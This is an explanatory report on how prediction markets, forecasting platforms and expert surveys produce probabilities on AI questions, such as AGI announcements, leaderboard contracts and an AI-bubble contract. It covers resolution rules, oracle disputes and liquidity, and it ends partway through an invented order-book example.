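# How reliable are prediction markets on AI questions, and how do they compare with expert surveys?

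## How markets, forecasting platforms and surveys each produce a probability

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens by a deadline and nothing otherwise, and traders and journalists read its price as the probability of the event. Polymarket and Kalshi, two real-money exchanges, handle billions of dollars of trades a month, according to an analysis in Asterisk (2026). About 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sport, and more than 80% of Polymarket's is on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. AI contracts account for a small share of trading on both, and cover events ranging from the next model release to the announcement of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

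Metaculus, a forecasting platform, collects probabilities from volunteers and scores them without any trading. Expert surveys ask researchers and other specialists questions about AI. A figure such as "13%" can come from a market, a forecasting platform or a survey, but each relies on different people with different incentives to be accurate.

### From purchase to payout

A new Polymarket contract starts with no shares and no price, according to the platform's documentation. Suppose a contract asks whether a certain company will release its next model by March 31, and one trader offers 13 cents for a Yes share while another offers 87 cents for a No share. The offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange matches them and converts that dollar into one Yes share and one No share. The dollars are USDC, a digital token that stands in for US dollars, as Dubach notes in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized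 Prediction Market*. Either trader can later sell their share at whatever price a buyer will pay.

The contract's resolution rule sets out what counts as Yes and which source settles it. On Polymarket, the token holders of an outside system called UMA vote on disputes. If the model came out in time, the Yes share pays a dollar, so a buyer who paid 13 cents makes 87 cents. Otherwise, the No share pays the dollar and the Yes buyer loses the 13 cents.

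A price of 13 cents can be read as a probability of 13% because of how traders calculate their expected profit. If a trader gives the event probability p and a Yes share costs c dollars, the share returns p on average, so she expects to make p − c. A No share costs 1 − c and returns 1 − p on average, so she expects to make c − p. At 13 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 20% expects to make 7 cents on each Yes share, and one who believes it is 5% expects to make 8 cents on each No share. Each trader's buying pushes the price towards her own estimate. The price stops moving when nobody with money to spare thinks further trading is worthwhile.

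### What the reading assumes

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, equate the price with a probability only for risk-neutral traders, who care only about the average payoff. They find this assumption reasonable for small stakes, but it fails when the event would make the traders richer or poorer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trader gives some AI breakthrough a 10% chance and expects it to cost her her job, so that an extra dollar would be worth one and a half times as much to her if it happened. For a contract that pays $1 in that event, she will pay up to the price c at which 0.10 × 1.5 × (1 − c) equals 0.90 × c, which is about 14 cents. She will pay more than 10 cents because the contract partly insures her against losing her job. A market full of traders like her would show 14% for an event that all of them put at 10%.

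Traders may also leave a price uncorrected because a bet would tie up their money until the deadline. In another invented example, a Yes share costs 13 cents, the deadline is two years away, and a well-informed trader is sure the true chance is 5%. She could buy No at 87 cents and expect 95 cents back, a gain of about 9%. But a savings account paying 5% a year would earn her just over 10% in that time, with no risk. Unless the exchange pays interest on her stake, she is better off not trading, so the price stays at 13 cents. The effect grows with the time left, from trivial for a contract that ends next week to serious for one that ends in 2030.

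A reliable price also requires enough money on both sides of the market. If a few hundred dollars could move the price, it may reflect little more than the opinion of whoever traded last. The figure shown on Polymarket may not be a price at which anyone can trade, because the site normally displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell.

Low prices are particularly suspect because bettors tend to overpay for long shots. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found this long-known bias on Tradesports, an early exchange. On July 23, 2003, with the S&P 500 share index at 985, traders were bidding $5 for a contract that would pay $100 if the index ended the year below 600. Prices on the much larger Chicago options market implied a value of about $1. The gap offered a small arbitrage profit and persisted for most of the summer. On this evidence, a price of 5 cents on an unlikely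 AI event could easily reflect a 1% chance.

### The argument for markets

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices bring together local knowledge that no central planner could collect. Wolfers and Zitzewitz apply this idea to forecasts, arguing that the prospect of profit gives people a reason to look for information and to trade on what they really believe, whatever they say in public. Trading then combines their views into a single number. Even if many traders are foolish or partisan, the price can still be reliable as long as the marginal trades that set it come from people seeking profit.

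Early prediction markets were more accurate than voter polls and one firm's planners, and about as accurate as a panel of professional forecasters. In the last week before each US presidential election from 1988 to 2000, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 points for the final Gallup polls. Inside Hewlett-Packard, a market with a few dozen traders forecast printer sales better than the firm's own planners did. The comparison with professional forecasters, which is closer to the subject of this report, comes from a market that banks opened in upcoming economic statistics. Its forecasts in the first year were about as accurate as a plain average of some 50 forecasters, though the sample was small (11 to 16 releases per statistic).

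Wolfers and Zitzewitz also list conditions for a prediction market to work well, and AI questions have trouble meeting several of them. The contract must be clear and easy to judge. People must want to trade it, which usually takes a topic in the news and some disagreement about the answer. Too much inside knowledge can discourage trading. Contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement drew little trade, plausibly because outsiders feared betting against someone who already knew. There must also be useful information to collect. Before and after the invasion of Iraq in 2003, traders were as wrong about weapons of mass destruction as the general public, because both relied on the same poor public evidence. A contract on AGI in the 2030s may have a similar problem, since nobody has the missing information and offering traders more money would not reveal it.

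### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecast was good, since an event with a 13% chance sometimes happens. Two common measures therefore use many forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In a well-calibrated market, about 13% of the events priced near 13 cents happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 13% scores 0.13² = 0.017 if the event does not happen and 0.87² = 0.757 if it does. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

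A well-calibrated forecaster can have a worse Brier score than a poorly calibrated one. In an invented example, two of ten events happen. Ann gives every event a 20% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16. Ben gives 70% to the two events that happen and 10% to the other eight. His calibration is imperfect, but his score of (2 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.026 is far better than Ann's because he gave higher probabilities to the events that happened.

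The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on her report, and the first is zero only when q = p, so her expected score is lowest, and so best, when she reports her true belief. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule. An organiser can use such a rule to reward accuracy without setting up a market.

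### The main sources

| Source | Who takes part | What they gain by being right | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, Kalshi | Traders with real money | One dollar per winning share, less its cost | A price in cents |
| Manifold | Traders with play money | More play money | A percentage |
| Metaculus | Volunteer forecasters | Points and a public record | A community forecast |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | Published AI researchers | Nothing beyond a fee for taking part | An averaged curve of probability by year |
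| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) | Invited experts, superforecasters, members of the public | Accuracy prizes on top of a fee | The median answer of each group |

Manifold lets users write their own contracts, so its contracts are far more varied than those on the real-money exchanges. As of January 2024, when the research group AI Impacts last updated its page *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, users could not convert Manifold's currency, Mana, into cash, but they could donate it to charity. Using play money may affect accuracy less than one would expect. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite an experiment on the 2003 American football season in which real-money and play-money exchanges forecast about equally well. They also report that the two kinds differed in August 2003, when George W. Bush's chance of re-election was priced at 67% with real money and 50% with play money.

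On Metaculus, people submit a probability or a date, and the site later awards or deducts points based on how they did against other users. In 2023, its headline forecast gave more weight to users who had been right before, according to Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. A market instead weights opinions by the money behind them, which is only loosely related to past accuracy because a rich newcomer can bet more than a careful, experienced trader.

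The Expert Survey on Progress in AI reaches far more specialists. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's October 2025 *FAQ*, which listed the 2024 results as forthcoming. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Because question wording can shift the answers, half the sample supplied probabilities for fixed years and the other half supplied years for fixed probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three points and averaged the curves. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the averaged curve reached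 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to address some weaknesses of earlier surveys. The panel answers five or six questions roughly every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts in the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have a proven record in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes set by proper scoring rules. Murphy and colleagues point out that earlier surveys paid respondents the same whether their answers were good or bad.

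How an organiser combines the answers can matter as much as who gives them. Suppose five experts put the chance of some milestone by 2035 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90% (invented figures). Averaging these, as the Expert Survey does, gives 37%, while taking the median, as LEAP usually does, gives 20%. A market among the same five people could settle almost anywhere between the extremes, depending on how much each person staked.

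LEAP's figures on AGI need a second look for another reason. In the round of April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median year was 2050, but only on the condition that such agreement comes at all. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. (The sum is rough, because medians from a group do not multiply exactly.)

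### The AI questions on offer

Contracts about companies cover events such as a model release, a stock market listing or a change of chief executive. They tend to be short-term, so the cost of waiting for a payout hardly matters, and a public announcement usually settles them. Their weakness is that staff at an AI company may know its release date weeks ahead. The price can jump because one of them traded, or trading can stay thin because everyone else fears that one will.

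Other contracts depend on a benchmark, which is a standard test for AI models, or on a leaderboard. Asterisk counts dozens of AI markets on the two real-money exchanges, with $25 million traded on which company will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" contracts settle by the rankings of Arena, a site where visitors vote on models' answers. These contracts suit a market well because the rankings are public and the wait is short. But traders are forecasting votes, and Asterisk's analyst, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, doubts that a correct forecast could help anyone choose a model or write a regulation.

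Questions about distant milestones, especially AGI, attract the most attention but fit the theory worst. Traders' money stays tied up for years, and because there is no agreed test for AGI, each question has to use a proxy. Of the two most popular AGI questions on Metaculus in 2023, one required a system that could pass the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and play video games. The other required a system that could give expert-level answers on any subject and assemble a Lego set. AI Impacts also raises a problem specific to AI. Many people think human-level AI could lead to human extinction, and a trader who expects that has no reason to buy Yes, however likely she thinks human-level AI is, because she would not be alive to collect.

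## Checking what the contract asks and whether its rules have changed

A contract's resolution rule, not its title, determines who gets paid, and Polymarket's documentation advises traders to read the rule before they buy. To understand what a price measures, readers need to know from the rule who has to act, what exactly they have to do, by when, and which source will be used to decide the outcome. They also need to check whether the rule has changed, because exchanges reword their rules from one contract to the next, and sometimes during trading.

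### AGI announcements and AGI tests

Polymarket's contract "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027" has an accurate title, since traders are betting on an announcement. Kalshi's equivalent has a more misleading title. The crypto wallet Solflare carries Kalshi's contracts, and its listing, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, gives a one-sentence rule that Yes pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI. OpenAI is the only source, so Yes would pay even if nobody had tested the system and every other laboratory rejected the claim.

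Kalshi also has a contract that covers any company, and Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives its much longer rule. The announcement must be official and come after the contract opened and before the deadline, the latest of which is January 1, 2031. The company must state outright that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count. A "company" can be any listed firm, or a private one that verifiably exists and has had coverage from at least two of the named news sources. This definition includes a small start-up with a little press coverage but seems to exclude a university or a government laboratory. Kalshi can confirm the announcement from the company, from filings with the US stock market regulator or from 19 news organisations. People with material non-public information may not trade, so in theory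 those who best know whether an announcement is coming should not influence the price.

Suppose the head of OpenAI says in an interview that the company has "basically built AGI". Under the any-company rule, traders could at least use the wording to argue about whether an interview is official and whether a statement qualified by "basically" is explicit. The one-sentence rule on OpenAI offers no guidance. Kalshi could reasonably pay Yes on one contract and not on the other.

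Metaculus's AGI questions depend on tests, such as the SAT and the Lego set in its two popular questions from 2023. The table shows how each question would treat two invented events. In the first, OpenAI officially claims AGI, but no one tests the system. In the second, a laboratory's system publicly passes all of a question's tests, but the laboratory never uses the term AGI.

| Question | What has to happen | OpenAI claims AGI, no test | System passes the tests, no claim |
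|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027 | OpenAI announces AGI | Yes | No |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces AGI | Yes | No |
| Kalshi, any company | A qualifying company explicitly announces AGI | Yes | No |
| Metaculus, easier question | One system passes the SAT and plays video games | No | Yes |
| Metaculus, harder question | One system gives expert-level answers and assembles a Lego set | No | Yes |

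The price of a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI combines several probabilities that a reader cannot separate. Suppose one trader sees a 10% chance that OpenAI will have a real AGI by the deadline. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the company would announce AGI if it had it, and a 4% chance if it did not. Her price is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.04, or 8.6 cents. Another trader sees only a 3% chance of a real AGI, but a 90% chance of an announcement if OpenAI has it and a 6% chance if it does not. His price is 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.06, or 8.5 cents. The two have little reason to trade with each other, even though their estimates for the technology differ by a factor of three. News about a company's reasons to claim AGI, such as a coming share sale, could also move the price without changing anyone's view of AI.

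Questions based on tests are closer to what most readers want to know, but the tests can require skills that many people don't consider necessary for AGI. If a system could do most office work but not assemble a toy, the harder Metaculus question would stay open long after many people had decided that AGI had arrived.

An explicit announcement by OpenAI would settle both of Kalshi's contracts as Yes, so the any-company contract should cost at least as much as the OpenAI one with the same deadline. If it is cheaper, either one of the prices is out of date or traders expect Kalshi to accept a vaguer statement from OpenAI under the OpenAI contract's shorter rule.

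### One leaderboard, several winners

Arena, a voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is the public scoreboard for contracts on the "best AI model". It publishes more than one ranking of the same models, so the contracts' rules are less safe than a public scoreboard makes them look. Arena's "style control" setting adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers, because voters tend to favour long, neatly laid-out ones. Rankings without style control leave that advantage in.

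Polymarket has used both orderings. Accrue, a site that lists Polymarket's contracts, preserves the rules for several of them. *Which company has best AI model end of October?* paid on the highest score on October 31, 2025, with style control off. Two months later, *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)* used the adjusted scores, as did *Which company has the top AI model end of January?*. In all three, a tie went to the company whose name came first in the alphabet. *Best AI model on April 17? (Style Control Off)*, from spring 2026, paid on individual models instead of companies and broke ties by the model's name.

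By mid-May 2026, Polymarket had switched its longer-running contracts from using models' scores to using their ranks. The newer wording appears in *Will Google have the best AI model at the end of June 2026?* on Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket prices. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* has the same rule with a later date.

| Contract | Order of models | Style control | If models tie |
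|---|---|---|---|
| "Best", October 31, 2025 | Score | Off | Company name |
| "Top", December 31, 2025 and January 31, 2026 | Score | On | Company name |
| "Best", April 17, 2026 (pays on models) | Score | Off | Model name |
| "Top", June 30, 2026 | Rank | On | Unrounded score, then company name |
| "Best", June 30 and December 31, 2026 | Rank | Off | Unrounded score, then company name |

Here is an invented leaderboard for three invented companies. The site displays whole numbers, and the figures in brackets are the values before rounding.

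| Company | Score, style control off | Score, style control on |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1501 (1500.6) | 1487 (1487.2) |
| Birch | 1501 (1501.3) | 1489 (1488.9) |
| Cedar | 1496 (1496.1) | 1493 (1493.4) |

If displayed scores count, the October 2025 rule resolves to Alder, which ties with Birch at 1501 and comes first alphabetically. The June 2026 "best" contract resolves to Birch, because its rule compares unrounded scores before using alphabetical order. Every contract with style control on resolves to Cedar. A headline saying that a market gives Cedar a 90% chance of having the best model could therefore be right about one Polymarket contract and badly wrong about another.

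All these rules use the leaderboard's standings at noon US Eastern time, so a model that takes first place at 1 p.m. that day is too late. If the leaderboard is offline at noon, the contract stays open until the site is back. Dates elsewhere on a page can be misleading. For the June contracts, Orrery lists the scheduled resolution as 00:00 UTC on June 30, which is 16 hours before the leaderboard check.

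A contract on which company finishes first also has different odds from one on which model does. Suppose Cedar has two models, with 40% and 30% chances of finishing first. A contract on Cedar should cost about 70 cents, while contracts on the two models should cost about 40 and 30 cents.

Polymarket's titles barely distinguish the two rankings, if at all. In the June 2026 contracts, "top" meant style control on and "best" meant style control off. On the morning of May 18, 2026, Anthropic stood at 64% in the "top" contract, according to Orrery's *Will Google have the top AI model at the end of June 2026?*, and at 72% in the "best" contract, although both contracts used the same deadline and website. Thin trading in the "top" contract may explain part of the eight-point gap, but a reader who took either figure as the chance that Anthropic would lead in June was implicitly choosing whether style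 control should apply.

### Rules that change during trading

Polymarket appears to have rewritten the rule for the June 2026 "top" contract while it was live. Trading opened on October 10, 2025, according to Polymarket's *Which company has top AI model end of June? (Style Control On)*. In a mid-May copy of that page, the contract settles on rank, as it does on Polymarket Explorer's page of the same title. But Accrue's page, also of the same title, gives a rule for the same contract and date that settles on score, in the wording Polymarket used in late 2025. Accrue's copy dates from early June, so the site most likely stored the original text and never updated it.

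The two copies more likely differ because the rules were rewritten than because the text came from different fields. Polymarket does keep one rule text for an event and another for each contract within it, as the field list published by the data company Dune shows. But by mid-May, both the event pages and Orrery's page for the single contract on Google had the rank wording.

The edit probably made little difference to the price. As long as Arena never places a lower score above a higher one, the model with the highest score ranks first, alone or tied, and the newer rule breaks ties in rank by score. The same company then wins under either version, unless two displayed scores are equal, in which case the edit can change which company wins. In the invented leaderboard above, a similar edit to a contract with style control off would move the dollar payout from holders of Alder shares to holders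 of Birch shares.

When a market rewrites a contract's rules during trading, the price chart continues unbroken even though the question has changed. A jump on the day of the edit may reflect the new rules rather than news about AI. Researchers who know the date of the edit can split the price history there and check whether the price moved.

Joining monthly contracts to their successors in one long chart of who is winning the AI race causes a larger distortion. A chart that switched from "best" to "top" on May 18 would have shown Anthropic losing eight points at once, even though no trader had changed their mind. When two contracts overlap, as these did, an analyst can estimate the effect of the different rules from the gap between their prices on the same day, and subtract it. Without an overlap, it is safest to keep the series separate.

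Exchanges also add official clarifications. Polymarket can publish "additional context" after trading has begun, and its documentation says these notes will not change the fundamental intent of a question. UMA's *What Are Prediction Market Clarifications?* describes them more loosely, as statements or updates to the criteria. Kalshi staff post notes when a rule confuses traders, but Kalshi's *Additional Details* says the exchange has no duty to do so.

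Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the record of 185,550 Polymarket questions from blockchain data and counted 1,549 clarifications by the questions' creators. At most one question in 120 received one. Nechepurenko also matched clarifications to the requests for an outcome that they affected. In 83% of these matches, the clarification came after the request existed but before anyone had proposed an answer. On newer contracts that period can cover much of the trading, so the creator may refine a question after early buyers have bought shares in it. A complete record of the market therefore includes a dated copy of the rule along with the price.

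### The AI bubble contract

On October 10, 2026, Polymarket gave a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of the year. The contract's resolution rule does not support reading this as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) did. On that reading, the article told investors hoping to buy after a sell-off that they were betting against the crowd.

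Under the rule, which Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* gives in full, Yes pays only if at least three of six events happen:

- Nvidia's closing share price is down 50% from its all-time high.
- SOXX, a fund that holds chip stocks, closes 40% below its all-time high.
- At least one of five hardware suppliers (TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro) closes 50% below its all-time high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
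- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, stays at or below $1.00 for five days in a row.

These conditions require a very large fall in share prices. Polymarket's *NVIDIA (NVDA) all-time high by ___?* puts Nvidia's record at $236.54, set during trading on May 14, 2026. Unless the shares have since set a new record, they would have to close at about $118 to meet the condition. Chip stocks could lose 35% of their value without meeting the condition on SOXX.

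An investor who had waited for a year-end sell-off in 2026 would have got one, but the contract could still pay No. In December 2026 the same outlet reported, in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, that the PHLX index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. If SOXX fell by the same proportion, it would be 40% below its high only if that high was at least 25% above its level at the start of October. Even then, the fall would count as only one of the three events.

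Some of the other conditions could be met in a boom. For example, a buyer might pay a record price for OpenAI, or the rent on an H100 might fall below a dollar because newer chips had made it obsolete. A collapse in funding for AI start-ups, however, would not count unless it led to one of the six events, and the rule explicitly excludes press reports of a downturn until three conditions have been met.

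Multiplying the conditions' probabilities doesn't give the chance of all of them being met either. Suppose each of the three share-price conditions has a 10% chance (an invented figure). The chance of all three would be 0.1% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. Shares in Nvidia, its suppliers and a chip fund tend to fall together, so the true chance is well above what independence would imply, and the contract is largely a bet on one very severe crash.

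The rule is also unclear about timing. The downturn has to come "by the specified date", but the three events have to occur "within 90 days" of the contract's timeframe. For the deadline of December 31, 2026, this might mean that only events from October 2 onwards count, or that the events must fall within 90 days of one another. A very loose reading could even extend the window to the end of March 2027, though the phrase "by the specified date" makes this less plausible. The ambiguity is unlikely to matter unless a crash comes close to the threshold, in which case people with money at stake would dispute it.

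A copy of Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* from August 2026 shows the contract at 12%. By October it had dropped to 6%. Having fewer weeks left for three extreme events to occur could explain the drop, even if traders had not become more confident in AI companies.

### Who decides the outcome

Most Polymarket contracts settle through UMA's "optimistic" oracle, which accepts an answer unless someone objects. Once the outcome seems known, a proposer submits it and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to dispute it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the contract pays out. A dispute leads to a new proposal, and if someone disputes that too, holders of UMA's token decide the answer. They debate it on Discord for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours. Polymarket says the whole process takes four to six days when a contract is disputed.

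According to the documentation, anyone can propose an answer, but Nechepurenko notes that a newer version of the oracle can restrict who may do so for a given question. The oracle can also return answers other than Yes or No. If it returns "too early", the question is asked again. If it returns "unknown", each Yes or No share pays 50 cents.

Most contracts never reach a vote. Nechepurenko counts 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the time set for resolution. But sport and cryptocurrency prices dominate Polymarket, and few people dispute a football score, so a 1% rate across the whole exchange is weak evidence about how smoothly a contract on an AGI announcement would settle.

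A contract's wording can make it hard to resolve even when nobody disputes the facts. In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reported that the contract on a peace deal required a "permanent" end to hostilities, so token holders had to decide whether an interim deal could count as permanent. An AI contract that depends on the word "official" or "achieved" could be hard to resolve for the same reason.

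Critics object most to who votes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decentralised prediction markets, found that the five largest UMA wallets held 45.6% of votes and the largest 13 held more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. Dina reported in June 2026 that nine holders controlled half the voting power. These figures count wallets. One person may own several, and one wallet may hold tokens for many customers, so the real concentration could be higher or lower.

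Voters may also have money on the contract they are judging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event has not happened and Yes shares have fallen to 2 cents. A large token holder could buy a million of them for $20,000 and collect $1 million if the vote resolved to Yes. UMA relies partly on voters' fear that a corrupt vote would wreck the token's value. Liu and colleagues point out that this penalty is unrelated to what an attacker could gain from one contract, and that it pays nothing to traders who lost out. Even honest voters have a reason to vote with the majority. *SoK* compares the vote to a beauty contest in which judges do best by guessing what the other judges will choose. The best guess is usually the truth, but it may not be once a few large holders have visibly backed another answer.

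In March 2025, a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April had about $7 million in trading. Liu and colleagues recount that no qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed resolving the contract as Yes, others challenged the proposal, and it still resolved as Yes. UMA's design defines the winning vote as the correct outcome, so the losing side had no higher body to appeal to. Liu and colleagues propose adding one that could confiscate the stakes of people who voted for a wrong answer.

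Kalshi decides outcomes itself, which removes the risk of a captured vote but leaves the exchange plenty of discretion. During the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone, and both exchanges had contracts on who would perform. According to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi interpreted its own terms more conservatively, so traders who bet on the same event got different results. The two exchanges could easily disagree again if an AI company made a half-serious claim to AGI.

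All of this affects the price before any dispute begins, because traders are forecasting the ruling as well as the event. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has a 2% chance of clearly announcing AGI by a deadline. If it doesn't, there is a 3% chance that the exchange will accept some vaguer statement as an announcement. A Yes share is then worth 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4.9 cents, and most of that comes from the chance of a generous ruling. The effect is worst at low prices, where many of the more dramatic AI contracts trade.

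### The case for literal rules

Literal rules let strangers agree on who won, which is a good reason to use them despite the complaint that AI contracts measure the wrong thing. Anyone can check whether a company used the word "achieved", or which name was first on a web page at noon. If a contract paid on whether AGI "really" existed, the answer would depend on a definition that experts still dispute, and on Polymarket a few large token holders could make the final decision. Traders would then have more reason to study how those holders vote than they do now, and less reason to study AI.

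Polymarket's short-term contracts on cryptocurrency prices require no judgement to resolve. The rule compares two readings from a fixed data feed, so the same readings always give the same result and there is no dispute process. The leaderboard contracts require almost no judgement. The AGI announcement contracts require more, because someone must judge what a company has said. Kalshi tries to narrow that judgement in advance with a list of excluded phrases.

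The reply is a convincing defence of how exchanges write their rules, but it doesn't justify a headline that gives the probability without the rule. "Polymarket gives a 6% chance that three of six extreme events will hit the AI industry by December" is clumsy, but it would still be accurate if chip stocks lost a quarter of their value.

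## Checking how much money stands behind the price

Even when a contract has a clear rule, its price may reflect the opinion of only one or two traders. Four measures help a reader judge how much money stands behind a price. The spread is the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. Depth is how much money people can trade before the price moves by a given amount. Volume is the total traded over the contract's life or a stated period, and open interest is the value of the positions people still hold. A contract can look active on one measure and almost inactive on another, so all four are worth checking.

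### Reading a contract page

In the autumn of 2026, the AI company Anthropic was preparing for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered seven contracts on different valuation ranges and an eighth on no IPO by the end of 2027. The page showed these figures on November 4, 2026. The best bids and spreads are calculated from the two "buy" prices, which are in cents.

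| Outcome | Displayed | Buy Yes | Buy No | Best bid for Yes | Spread | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | 2% | 2.4 | 99.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | $12,323 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 6% | 7.8 | 94.9 | 5.1 | 2.7 | $19,467 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 66% | 68.3 | 37.3 | 62.7 | 5.6 | $67,976 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 18% | 21.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7% | 11.1 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 7.9 | $52,326 |
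| $2.25–2.50 trillion | Under 1% | 0.6 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | $17,232 |
| $2.50 trillion or more | Under 1% | 0.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $12,378 |
| No IPO by end of 2027 | 2% | 2.5 | 99.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | $10,447 |

The "7%" for the band from $2.00 to $2.25 trillion was the midpoint between the 11.1 cents a buyer of Yes had to pay and the 3.2 cents a seller of Yes would get. The 3.2 cents comes from the price of No. Because a Yes and a No share add up to a dollar, an offer to sell No at 96.8 cents is equivalent to an offer to buy Yes at 3.2 cents. A trader who put the chance at 4% and one who put it at 10% would both have found no offer worth taking. Adding the two "buy" prices and subtracting 100 gives the spread, which here is 7.9 cents.

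The page also showed several figures for the leading band. The midpoint appeared as 65.5% in one place and 66% in another. The question-and-answer section showed 68%, the price of buying Yes, and a written summary showed 62.8%, which may have been an older price. A journalist could have quoted any of these and linked to the same page.

Exactly one of the eight outcomes has to happen, so their true probabilities add up to 100%. The midpoints added up to about 101%, but they were averages of buy and sell offers that were far apart. Buying one Yes share in every outcome would have cost $1.14 for a certain payout of $1, and selling one of each would have brought in only 88 cents.

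The spread on the $2.00–2.25 trillion band was about 110% of the price, which is unusually wide even for a cheap contract. Dubach measured the order books of 600 Polymarket contracts in early 2026 and found a median spread of about 18% of the price for contracts under 10 cents, compared with 4% for those near 50 cents. His sample was mostly cryptocurrency and sport, and he did not report AI contracts separately.

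Measuring depth requires adding up the offers at each price in the order book. The best offer is usually only a small part of the total. In the typical contract Dubach studied, the best prices held about 14% of the money available at the ten best levels, so an order too large to fill at the best price would get a worse price than the one displayed.

Volume is the easiest figure to find, but it is also the easiest to misread because it includes trades from weeks or months ago. The $1.75–2.00 trillion band had almost twice the volume of the leading band, although traders now thought it much less likely. According to the page's summary, they had earlier expected a valuation of about $2 trillion. The page did not show open interest.

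### The contract on OpenAI and AGI

In late May 2026, Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 had a one-cent spread, much narrower than the Anthropic band's. But traders had exchanged only about $77,000 over the contract's life, and about $8 in a day. One small offer to buy and one small offer to sell, a cent apart, are enough to produce that spread, even if nobody takes either.

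The $8 may overstate the money spent. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* that Polymarket's volume figures carry a dollar sign but count shares. If the $8 meant eight Yes shares at, say, 13 cents each, the day's buyers spent about a dollar.

Open interest is meant to show how much money is still at stake, but published figures for the same contract can differ widely because sites measure it differently. Suppose people hold 10,000 Yes shares and 10,000 No shares, and Yes costs 13 cents. The exchange holds $10,000 to pay the winners $1 a share. A site that values only the Yes shares at the current price would report $1,300, while one that counts both kinds of share would report 20,000. Readers should check that two figures use the same definition before treating the difference as a rise or fall.

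Volume also sets a rough ceiling on the money at stake in a contract, because two people can't hold opposite sides of a bet without at least one trade, which counts towards volume. If the $77,000 was a count of shares, no more than about $77,000 could have been at stake in the AGI contract in late May. The true figure was probably well below that, since some trades only pass existing shares from one person to another. If a site showed more than $77,000 for the same date, the figure was probably a measure of something else.

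### What it costs to move a price

Suppose the order book for an AI contract looks like this. All the figures are invented.

| Price of Yes | Shares on offer | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 21 cents | 500 for sale | $105 |
| 18 cents | 400 for sale | $72 |
| 16 cents | 300 for sale | $48 |
| 15 cents | 300 for sale | $45 |
| 14 cents | 200 for sale | $28 |
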